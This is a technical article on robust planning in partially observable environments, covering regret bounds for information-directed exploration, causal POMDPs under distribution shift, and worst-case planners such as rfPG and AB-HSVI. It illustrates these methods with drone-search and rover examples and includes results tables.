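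Other solvers might have done better. Laouar and colleagues explain that tree-search planners such as POMCP struggle when there are many possible observations, because the search spreads across them and does not look far ahead. This may have happened in the light-dark task, where readings can take any value. *Sequential Monte Carlo for Policy Optimization in Continuous POMDPs* (2025) found that methods that explicitly reason over beliefs learned to move towards the light first and then the target. The comparison also lacks a version of C-IDS without the bonus, which would show how much the bonus contributes.

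The experiment does not test generalisation to unseen contexts either, because it uses the same two contexts for training and testing. In both, the reward is on the light side, so an agent can succeed by staying wherever its readings are accurate. In a new context with the reward on the dark side, that rule would lead the agent away from it. In the simplified version, an agent that identified the light side correctly after one reading would score −20 or −16, depending on which side was light.

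### What the regret bound assumes

Shi and colleagues also prove a bound on regret, the return lost compared with an agent that knows the context. Over K episodes of T steps each, with rewards of at most R_max and |C| contexts, the expected total is at most of the order of

T · R_max · √(K · log|C| / η).

If η stays the same, a hundred times as many episodes lead to only ten times as much regret, so the average regret per episode approaches zero.

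One part of the proof limits what the agent gives up to gain information. Let Δ be the expected return that the chosen policy sacrifices compared with the policy that has the highest expected return, and let I be the information it gains. The agent could have chosen that other policy and sacrificed nothing, so it accepts a sacrifice only if the bonus covers it:

Δ ≤ τ · I

All episodes together can supply at most log|C| units of information, so the total sacrifice is at most τ · log|C|. With two contexts and τ = 0.2, this limit is 0.2 points if we measure information in bits. The ratio Δ / I is a variant of the *information ratio*, which Russo and Van Roy's *Learning to Optimize via Information-Directed Sampling* (2014) defines as the squared regret divided by the information gained.

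The rest of the regret comes from not knowing the context yet. For this part, the proof requires every episode to remove at least a fraction η of the remaining uncertainty. Shi and colleagues argue that some positive η must exist because the numbers of contexts and episodes are finite. That does not follow, because an episode may provide no information.

Suppose contexts A and B are equally likely. A safe option earns 0.6 in both and reveals nothing about the context. A risky option earns 1 in A and 0 in B, so it earns 0.1 less on average but reveals the context, which is one bit of information. If τ is 0.05, C-IDS chooses the safe option, learns nothing and faces the same choice in the next episode. If the context is A, it earns 0.4 less per episode than it would with the risky option, or 400 less over 1,000 episodes. In this example, η is zero and the bound is infinite.

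*Regret Bounds for Information-Directed Reinforcement Learning* (Hao and Lattimore, 2022) adds the same kind of bonus in problems where the agent sees the state but does not know the dynamics. The bonus's weight grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes, which makes sense because information is more useful if the agent can use it for longer. Conversely, *Information-directed sampling for bandits* (2025) defines information so that its influence on the choice disappears as the discount factor approaches zero.

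The bound also requires the context to stay the same in every episode, although Shi and colleagues' problem statement allows it to change between episodes. If each episode has a newly drawn context, total regret grows in proportion to the number of episodes, as Hallak and colleagues pointed out. In the simplified light-dark task, an agent that knows the context scores 18 and the policy with four readings averages 8, so the policy loses an average of ten points per episode. The bound therefore doesn't cover Shi and colleagues' experiment, which draws contexts at random, or a rescue service whose drone searches a different valley each time.

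### Describing a new environment by what has changed

C-IDS treats each context as a complete POMDP of its own. *Planning Under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2026) instead describes a new environment by the parts of the model that have changed. For example, a delivery rover in a new city may face different friction while its camera works as before.

A *causal POMDP* divides the state into variables, each with its own rule for how it changes:

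T(s′ | s, a) = T₁(v₁′ | a, parents of v₁′) · T₂(v₂′ | a, parents of v₂′) · …

A variable's parents are the variables that directly affect it. Ceriscioli and Mohan count observations as variables, so a faulty sensor also changes one of the rules relating variables to their parents. They represent a shift σ as an *intervention*, a deliberate change to one or more of these rules, and describe it with a matrix whose entry p_ij is the probability that the shift turns value i into value j.

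The beacon's reversed detector is a simple case. A single matrix that swaps strong and weak readings gives the correct probabilities whichever side the beacon is on, and the rest of the model doesn't change.

If the agent does not know which shift has occurred, it keeps a joint belief over states and shifts. After action a and observation o, Bayes' rule gives

b′(s′, σ) ∝ O(o | s′) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a; σ) · b(s, σ).

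As in the Bayes-adaptive approach, this is a belief over pairs of state and context, with the shift as the context. The causal structure also lets a designer construct contexts that training did not include. In the light-dark task, the designer could let the light side and the rewarded side change separately, which gives four combinations instead of two. If all four are equally likely, accurate readings reveal where the light is but not which side is rewarded, so a planner would assign no value to taking readings.

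### Why the value function keeps its shape

Solvers such as Perseus represent the value function as the maximum of a finite set of linear functions, one for each plan. This makes the function *piecewise linear and convex*, like the V-shaped graph for the beacon. Ceriscioli and Mohan prove, by induction on the number of actions left, that the value function keeps this property under an unknown shift.

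With one action left, the value of each choice is its average reward, weighted by the joint belief, which is linear in that belief. A longer plan consists of a first action and a shorter plan for each possible observation. To find its value, we multiply the probability of each observation by the value of the shorter plan at the updated belief, and add the results. Bayes' rule divides the updated belief by the probability of that same observation, so the two cancel and the sum is still linear in the original belief. The agent picks the best of finitely many plans, and the maximum of finitely many linear functions is piecewise linear and convex. The unknown shift changes the coefficients of these functions but not their form:

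V(b) = max over α of Σ α(s, σ) · b(s, σ), summed over all states and shifts

If the shifts form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum over σ.

Existing solvers can therefore work in principle, but the problem may be too large for them. With three actions and two possible observations, a four-step plan has 15 decision points, so there are 3¹⁵, or about 14 million, possible plans. A hundred possible shifts would also make the list of numbers for each plan a hundred times as long. Ceriscioli and Mohan report no experiments that would show how large a problem these solvers can handle.

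Observations may also fail to identify the shift. In their example, a fair coin starts landing heads 75% of the time. One explanation is that the shift leaves heads alone and turns half the tails into heads. Another is that it turns all tails into heads and half the heads into tails. Both give 75%, so more tosses of this coin cannot distinguish them. If the same shift affected a coin that originally landed heads 80% of the time, the first explanation would predict 90% heads and the second 60%. An agent that has watched a faulty mechanism in only one situation may therefore not know how it will behave in another.

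The proof also relies on a probability distribution over the possible shifts. Ceriscioli and Mohan suggest a uniform one if the designer has no prior knowledge, but that is still an assumption about how often each shift occurs. They note that the value function may not be piecewise linear and convex under more general kinds of uncertainty about the model.

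## Planning for the worst environment in a known set

Ceriscioli and Mohan's planner needs a probability for every possible shift. A rescue team may be able to list the kinds of valley it might have to search without knowing how likely each one is. In *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs*, Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2025) call such a list a *hidden-model POMDP*, a finite set of POMDPs with no probabilities attached. The POMDPs share their states, actions and observations but may differ in their transitions and rewards. Their method, rfPG, looks for a single policy with the highest possible return in whichever member of the set is worst for that policy.

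### Average return and worst-case return

Domain randomisation maximises the average return over contexts. The worst-case objective is instead

max over π of [ min over c of V(π, c) ],

where V(π, c) is again the expected return of policy π in context c. Suppose a drone can choose among three search plans, and the table gives its chance of finding the hiker before dark.

| Plan | Open valley | Steep valley | Average if equally likely | Worst case |
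|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the strongest signal | 90% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
| Search the gullies first | 40% | 70% | 55% | 40% |
| Fly a regular grid | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Draw one of the first two at random | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |

The average objective selects the first plan. If the drone must commit to one plan, the worst-case objective selects the grid. The drone can guarantee a higher success rate, 56.7% in both valleys, by following the signal with probability 1/3 and searching the gullies with probability 2/3.

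An ordinary POMDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but planning for the worst environment may require randomness. Brice, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) prove in *Multi-Environment POMDPs with Finite-Horizon Objectives* that with n environments, choosing at random among at most n deterministic policies is enough for an optimal policy. The guarantee is an average over the random draw, so a drone that draws the first plan and is in a steep valley still has only a 30% chance of success.

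### A controller with two memory nodes

Galesloot and colleagues represent the policy as a *finite-state controller*, which has a fixed number of memory nodes and stores nothing about the past except its current node. In node n, after observation z, the controller draws its next action from the probability distribution δ(n, z) and its next node from the distribution η(n, z).

In their example, an agent crosses a small grid to reach an exit. It cannot see its position, only whether there is an obstacle in its current row. Wind sometimes pushes it south instead of letting it move in the direction it chose. The obstacle is in a different place in each of three environments, and the agent loses 100 points for hitting it. A controller optimised for one environment does well there, but hits the obstacle once or more on average in at least one of the other two.

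A controller with a single node must use the same action probabilities whenever it observes a clear row, whether it has just started or has already moved up. A second node lets it use different probabilities in the two cases. rfPG found a two-node controller that identifies its configuration and moves up at least twice to counter the wind. In every configuration, its expected penalty is equivalent to at most a 2% chance of hitting the obstacle once.

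A small controller also has the advantage that a program can calculate its expected return exactly. Together, the controller and a POMDP form a Markov chain, a random process with no choices left to make, whose states are pairs of a POMDP state s and a node n. The value of each pair satisfies

V(s, n) = R(s, n) + Σ P(s′, n′ | s, n) · V(s′, n′),

where the sum runs over all possible next pairs. This is a system of linear equations. A recurrent network has a continuous memory, so engineers usually have to estimate its return from simulated episodes, which could miss a rare failure.

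### Finding the worst environment and improving the controller there

rfPG starts with a random controller and repeats two steps until time runs out:

1. A verification tool called PAYNT finds the POMDP in which the current controller has its lowest expected return.
2. The program takes ten gradient steps that adjust the controller to raise its return in that POMDP.

If θ stands for the numbers that determine the controller's probabilities, each gradient step is essentially

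θ ← θ + α · ∇J_worst(θ),

where J_worst is the return in the POMDP from the first step and α is the step size. The worst-case return is the lowest of many curves, one for each POMDP, so it has a kink wherever a different POMDP becomes the worst. There is no ordinary gradient at a kink, but the slope of one of the lowest curves still gives a useful direction, called a *subgradient*.

If the drone follows the signal with probability q and otherwise searches the gullies, its success rate in per cent is 40 + 50q in the open valley and 70 − 40q in the steep one. At q = 0.2 these rates are 50 and 62, so the open valley is worse and the program raises q. With a step size of 0.004, q rises to 0.4 and the rates become 60 and 54. The steep valley is now worse, so the next step lowers q to 0.24, where the rates are 52 and 60. The worst-case rate has risen from 50 to 54 and then fallen to 52. Because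 a step can lower the worst-case rate, rfPG keeps the best controller it has found so far.

The program computes the worst-case return of the controller it delivers, but does not establish whether a better controller exists. *On the Complexity Gap Between POMDPs and Multi-Environment POMDPs* (Bovy, Probine and colleagues, 2026) shows why limited memory makes the search harder. The best controller of a given size can be deterministic for a single POMDP, but for a set of POMDPs it may need to choose a plan at random and remember the choice. A drone without a spare memory node would have to choose again at every step, so it would keep switching between the signal and the gullies.

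### Evaluating a hundred thousand environments together

Checking every POMDP separately would be too slow for a large set, so Galesloot and colleagues merge whatever the environments have in common. For each state and action, they group the environments in which that action has the same effect and earns the same reward. In the grid example, the first move has the same effect wherever the obstacle is, so all three environments form one group. A move into a possible obstacle position splits the environments into two groups, those with the obstacle there and those without.

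The merged model can be much smaller than a list of separate environments. For example, seventeen independent yes-or-no features give 131,072 environments. If each feature changes only one action in one state, the merged model can represent them all with 34 variants of those actions.

PAYNT can then evaluate many environments together by calculating the controller's return against a hypothetical opponent who may switch to a different group at every step. This return is no higher than the controller's return in the worst of those environments. If it is still higher than the lowest return found so far, none of those environments can be the worst, and PAYNT can discard them all. Otherwise, it can split the set into smaller ones and repeat the calculation.

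This works well only if the environments are largely alike. Real valleys that differ at every point would leave little to merge.

### Results on environments left out of training

Galesloot and colleagues tested rfPG on six simulated problems. Two are grids with fixed obstacles, and in a third, called Avoid, the obstacles are patrolling opponents. The others involve sending data packets over a network, choosing tasks for a Mars rover with a limited battery, and managing the power of an electronic component.

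For each problem, every method had an hour to train on the same ten randomly drawn POMDPs. Each policy's score was its worst-case return over the full set. The baselines were a POMDP solver called SAYNT and ordinary gradient ascent, each used in two ways. One version solved the ten POMDPs separately and kept the policy with the best worst case. The other maximised the average over all ten. The table shows the averaging versions and rfPG, with scores scaled so that an rfPG controller trained on the full set gets 1.

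| Problem | Environments | SAYNT, average of ten | Gradient ascent, average of ten | rfPG, worst of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles, 10 × 10 grid | 81 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Network | 140 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| Avoid | 1,600 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.23 |
| Rover | about 6,000 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 grid | about 12,000 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Power management | about 131,000 | 0.64 | 0.62 | 0.91 |

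Nearly all the environments in the larger sets were new to these policies. rfPG clearly generalised better in power management. In most of the other problems, its lead over gradient ascent on the average was small. In Avoid, the standard errors are about 0.4, so its lead there could easily be chance. A baseline that ran out of time received the score of a random policy, so some gaps may reflect slow computation rather than the choice of objective.

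Training on the full set helped most when the set was large. Domain randomisation chooses a random POMDP in each round. In power management, this gave much worse and less stable results than looking for the worst POMDP. In the network problem, which had 140 environments, random choice was almost as good.

The number of states limits rfPG more than the number of environments, because each gradient calculation covers the entire state space. In *Finite-State Controllers for (Hidden-Model) POMDPs using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Hudák, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) developed a successor called Lexpop. It trains a recurrent network on a growing collection of worst-case POMDPs, extracts a small controller that imitates the network, and verifies that controller. The next table gives worst-case returns after an hour, averaged over the middle half of the runs.

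| Problem | Environments | States | rfPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 6,000 | 86 | 299 | 295 |
| Obstacles, 8 × 8 grid | 12,000 | 380 | −205 | −218 |
| Drone | 3,200 | 44,000 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Moving obstacles | 400 | 262,000 | −2,114 | −87 |

For the last two problems, Hudák and colleagues had to restrict rfPG to a single memory node to get any result within the hour. Even its normal limit of four nodes would seriously handicap an odour search, where the searcher must track thousands of possible source positions.

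### An adversary that chooses the initial belief

*Multi-environment POMDPs*, which Bovy and colleagues introduced in 2025, express the same idea but also let the observation function differ directly between environments. In their bird-conservation problem, the environments come from experts who disagree. One expert thinks a low population has a 60% chance of staying low after a campaign to control feral cats, while another puts the chance at 20%. The planner has no basis for judging how likely each expert is to be right.

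Bovy and colleagues add the environment to the state, as in the enlarged POMDP over pairs (s, c). An adversary then chooses the initial belief, which means choosing the probability of each environment. For the drone, let p be the probability that the valley is open. If the drone knew p, its best success rate in per cent would be

V(p) = max(30 + 60p, 70 − 30p, 50).

The adversary picks the lowest point of this graph, p = 4/9, where V is 56.7. The random choice between the first two plans guarantees the same value. The minimax theorem from game theory shows that these two values are always equal. A linear program, a standard optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently, finds the adversary's belief, and a companion program finds the probabilities with which the agent should draw its plans.

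In larger problems, the planner does not have the full list of useful plans. Bovy and colleagues' algorithm, *AB-HSVI* (adversarial-belief heuristic search value iteration), builds the list as it goes. It keeps a lower and an upper bound on the value of every belief and repeats three steps:

1. Use the linear program to find the initial belief with the lowest value, according to the lower bound.
2. Search possible futures from that belief and tighten both bounds.
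3. Find the lowest belief again, and stop if the bounds there are close enough.

Suppose the planner knows only the signal and grid plans. The lowest value is then 50, which holds for any p up to 1/3. A search from p = 0 finds that going to the gullies is worth 70 at that p. Adding this plan to the list moves the lowest point to p = 4/9.

Bovy and colleagues tested AB-HSVI on RockSample, in which a rover on a grid earns 10 points for sampling a good rock and loses 10 for a bad one. The planner knows how many rocks are good but not which ones, and each possible set of good rocks is an environment. The rover can check rocks from a distance with a noisy sensor. The table gives results on a 3 × 3 grid.

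| Good rocks | Environments | Return when told the environment | Return when told a wrong one | Worst-case policy | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 2 | 16.31 to 17.65 | −1.35 to −0.84 | 15.55 | 2.1 times |
| 2 of 3 | 3 | 23.75 to 26.22 | 5.70 to 9.07 | 22.56 | 5.5 times |
| 1 of 3 | 3 | 15.88 to 17.60 | −0.88 to −0.41 | 14.17 | 17.7 times |
| 1 of 4 | 4 | 17.17 to 18.07 | −1.35 to −0.45 | 14.37 | 65.1 times |

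The last column compares the planning time with the time needed to solve each environment separately. For four environments, solving them separately took 44 seconds and finding the worst-case policy took 47 minutes. The worst-case policy earns within about four points of a rover that knows which rocks are good, while a rover with the wrong information usually loses points. The comparison does not include a policy that assumes the environments are equally likely, which would also check the rocks. The table therefore shows the benefit of allowing for several environments, but not how much of that benefit comes from planning for the worst one.

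Newer algorithms have reduced the computing time. Brice and colleagues record each plan's return in every environment and discard any plan that another matches or beats in all of them. On one robot-navigation problem with a horizon of two steps, their method took 0.02 seconds, compared with 304 seconds for AB-HSVI. But the computing time grows steeply with the number of steps, and the longest plans they computed had only seven steps. An odour search that takes 60 steps is far beyond this range.

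### How much average return the worst case costs

The usual objection to worst-case planning is that it gives up return in likely environments to protect against unlikely ones. Galesloot and colleagues report each policy's return in all ten training environments for one run on the 8 × 8 obstacle grid, which allows a direct comparison.

| Policy | Average of ten | Worst of ten | Worst of the full set |
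|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent on the average | −119 | −173 | −230 |
| rfPG trained on the same ten | −133 | −149 | −220 |

rfPG gave up 14 points on average to gain 24 in the worst of the ten environments. In the environment where the averaging policy did best, the cost was much higher, at 57 points.

Whether this is a good trade depends on how likely each environment is. The drone's random choice beats the signal plan on average only if the probability of an open valley is below 4/9. If 90% of valleys are open, the signal plan succeeds 84% of the time, 27 percentage points more than the random choice. A team with reliable records of past searches should use them to estimate the odds. Without such records it would have to guess, and Brice and colleagues warn that optimising an average under an arbitrary prior can hide poor performance in one of the environments.

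The worst-case objective also depends on which environments people choose to include in the set. Suppose the team adds a canyon where the first two plans succeed 5% of the time and the grid 10%. The canyon is now the worst environment for every plan, so the planner always chooses the grid. It gains five percentage points in the canyon and loses 6.7 in each of the other valleys, even if the team will almost certainly never search a canyon.

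Minimising the largest regret would avoid this. Plans differ by at most five points in the canyon, so the canyon would not affect the choice. The drone would follow the signal with probability 5/9 and otherwise search the gullies, and its regret would be at most 22 points in any environment. But its guaranteed success rate in the original two valleys would fall from 57% to 48%.

Both objectives compare returns across environments, so the rewards must be on the same scale. Bovy and colleagues advise experts to agree on a scale before anyone combines their models, since a difference in units could otherwise determine which environment the planner treats as the worst.

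### What the guarantee covers

The guarantee applies only to environments in the set. On the obstacle grid, −149 was a lower bound on rfPG's return in the ten environments it trained on, but its return fell to −220 in the worst environment in the full set. Similarly, a planner could guarantee an odour searcher's performance in a more turbulent wind by including that wind in the set, but the guarantee would not extend to a third wind.

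A performance guarantee for every environment in a known set may not hold for conditions halfway between two of them. Suppose a policy succeeds when, and only when, two independent readings agree. If the chance of a strong reading is 0 in one environment and 1 in the other, the readings always agree and the policy always succeeds in both. In an environment where the chance is 0.5, the readings agree only half the time, so the policy fails half the time. A designer who replaces a continuous range of winds with a few examples therefore needs a separate argument about the winds in between.

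The environment must also stay the same throughout the episode. A change in wind direction midway is covered only if the designer builds it into one of the models. Other robust methods let the environment change at every step, but Galesloot and colleagues consider this too cautious when the real environment is fixed. Galesloot adds in Robohub's *Learning robust controllers that work across many partially observable environments* (2025) that the tests used simulated problems with discrete states, and that real systems will require methods for continuous states.

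For a fixed policy and a minimum acceptable return, *Robustness Analysis of POMDP Policies to Observation Perturbations* (2026) calculates how far the observation function can deviate from the model before the policy's return may fall below that minimum. An engineer who already has a policy can then compare this margin with measurements of the real sensor, without first listing the possible environments.
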